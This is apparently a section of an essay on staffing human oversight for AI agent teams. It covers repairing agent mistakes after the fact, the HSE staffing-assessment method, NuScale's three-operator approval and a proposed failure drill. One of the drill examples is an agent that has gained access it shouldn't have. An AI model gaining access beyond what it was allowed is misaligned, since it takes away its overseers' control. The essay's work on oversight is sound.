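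### When it is better to repair mistakes later

Checking agents' work before it is published can waste time when mistakes are minor and easy to reverse. Suppose agents make 100 small text edits, two of them wrong, and each mistake takes half an hour to correct once a reader reports it. Checking each edit for 15 minutes would take 25 hours, while correcting the two mistakes would take one. Even if 20 edits were wrong, correcting them would take only ten hours. Checking all 100 would also leave the team less time to check changes that could do lasting damage.

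This argument assumes that someone notices the mistakes and that undoing them works. Waghmare and Sufi tested what happens when a colleague edits a file after an agent changes it. Restoring the saved copy removed the agent's edit but also erased the colleague's work. A more careful method combined the versions when the edits were in separate paragraphs, but left overlapping edits unresolved. In a database test, deleting a table the agent had created made the database look exactly as it had before, but also destroyed a row that someone had since added.

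These tests show that a mistake can become harder to reverse while it goes unnoticed. They were small and designed to probe particular claims, so they don't measure how often undoing fails. A team that plans to repair mistakes later still needs a quick way to find them, and should practise the repair on files that people have kept using since the mistake.

### How chemical plants test their staffing

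A team could use all these methods well and still have too few people to handle an emergency. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) had a similar worry about chemical companies that were cutting control-room staff, and commissioned a method for testing staffing. *Assessing the safety of staffing arrangements for process operations* (Brabazon and Conlin, 2001) explains that the method identifies when a plant has too few people but doesn't calculate a minimum or ideal number.

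Assessors begin by choosing plausible accidents, including those with the worst consequences and those that create the most work for operators. For each one, they specify who is on duty, where those people are, who could help, and how long the staff have to return the plant to safety. They then ask whether the staff could detect the problem, diagnose it and recover within that time. If staffing is different at night or on weekends, they may need to assess the accident again for those times.

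The questions have yes-or-no answers and form eight decision trees. The first question in one tree is whether someone is always in the control room. If not, the assessors compare the operator's longest absence with the shortest time in which an accident could become unrecoverable. They also consider what would happen if the operator fell on the way back. If the plant has no reliable alarm or backup, and no good justification for going without, it fails the assessment.

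Separate scales rate factors such as training, fatigue and how the company manages change. A plant must fully meet one level before it can claim the next. Brabazon and Conlin left out a total score because good results in one area could hide poor results in another.

At one site, an operator worked alone and sometimes left the control room. Assessors using the method found that a contractor who caused a toxic gas leak might waste time looking for the operator instead of calling security. Two contractors gave the right answer when asked what they would do, but the assessors still suggested putting up a reminder. This example suggests that a plant that fails the assessment doesn't always need more staff, because it may be able to reassign tasks, change its procedures or improve its equipment.

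The trials, at two companies, covered only some of the possible accidents and tested whether people could use the method. They didn't show that plants passing the assessment have fewer accidents. The method became established anyway. HSE's *Human factors* page on staffing calls the report essential guidance for assessing staffing before and after a change, and the Energy Institute's *Safe staffing arrangements* extends the method to automated plants.

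### Three operators for twelve reactors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission took a different approach after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and in 1983 it set minimum numbers of licensed operators for every nuclear plant. Its rules require an operator at the controls for each fuelled reactor. A plant designed by the company NuScale could have up to 12 small reactor modules and one control room, so it would need up to 12 operators at the controls.

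NuScale first proposed six operators, then three. The NRC's staff accepted three in May 2021, and NuScale (2021) published their evaluation with a summary of its tests. Two three-person crews each worked through three scenarios in a simulator of the 12-module control room. In one, nothing the crew did could prevent damage to a reactor core. Another combined a severe event in one module with problems in a second, and the third affected every module at once. The scenarios also included automation failures.

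The crews completed every task that had a time limit within that limit. They rated their workload from 0 to 100, and the average ranged from 13 to 21 depending on the role, with a peak of 80 for a supervisor in the scenario with unavoidable core damage. On tests of whether they knew the state of the plant, they scored 97% on average.

Six successful trials can't show that a crew is highly reliable. Even if the trials were independent and equally difficult, the results would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 39%. The case for three operators therefore depends heavily on the plant's design. In the accidents that the plant must be built to withstand, operators don't need to do anything to keep it safe. Rarer accidents require at most two important actions, and a single operator can carry out either from the control room. In the most urgent case NuScale analysed, the crew had about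 90 minutes. The displays also show threats to safety and link to the right procedures. Other staff handle refuelling and calls to outside agencies. A plant that lacks these features can't rely on the approval without further evaluation.

The staffing plan lets one of the three operators be elsewhere on the site, but all three were in the control room for every trial, a gap that is especially relevant to small teams. The NRC asked about this and accepted it because the two remaining operators could easily perform the necessary actions. That is reasonable for reactors that can keep themselves safe without help. It would be a poor assumption for a team whose agents keep making changes while nobody is watching, so the number of modules per operator is no guide to the number of agents per person.

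### A staffing test for teams with agents

Nobody designed these methods for AI agents, but a team could combine the HSE's time limits and worst cases with NuScale's simulated emergencies. The following test is a proposal, and no study has yet shown that it predicts how well a team will handle a real failure:

1. Choose several realistic failures, including the most damaging ones and those that would create the most work. Examples are a wrong deletion, a series of mistaken payments, and an agent that has gained access it shouldn't have.
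2. For each failure, decide in advance how long the team has before the damage becomes permanent.
3. Plant the failure in a separate copy of the system at the team's busiest time, while people continue their normal work. Have one person stay away, preferably the one who knows the affected part best.
4. Record how long the others take to notice the failure, find its cause and make the system safe. Check whether the repair destroyed any later work, and which normal reviews people skipped to make time for it.

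Suppose the invented team plants the deletion of accounts for customers who pay once a year. A billing program will cancel their subscriptions in six hours, so the team must restore the accounts before then. The two people present notice the deletion after four hours, find the cause in one and restore the accounts in two. They finish an hour late, even though they handled the problem well once they noticed it.

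Hiring someone might help, but an automatic alert for sudden drops in the number of accounts could save several hours at much lower cost. The team could also make every deletion wait two days before it becomes final. If neither were possible, it could run fewer agents at busy times or stop them from deleting accounts at all.

The test takes people away from real work when they have the least time to spare. They will probably watch more closely than usual if they know a drill is coming, so only the person running it should know the date. A team that passes ten tests out of ten could still have a failure rate of about one in four, so the test is better at exposing weaknesses than at proving that a team is large enough.

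The assessment is most useful before a person leaves or the team adds many more agents. Brabazon and Conlin advise plants to assess a staffing change before making it, revise the plan until it is at least as safe as the existing arrangement, and assess it again within six months.
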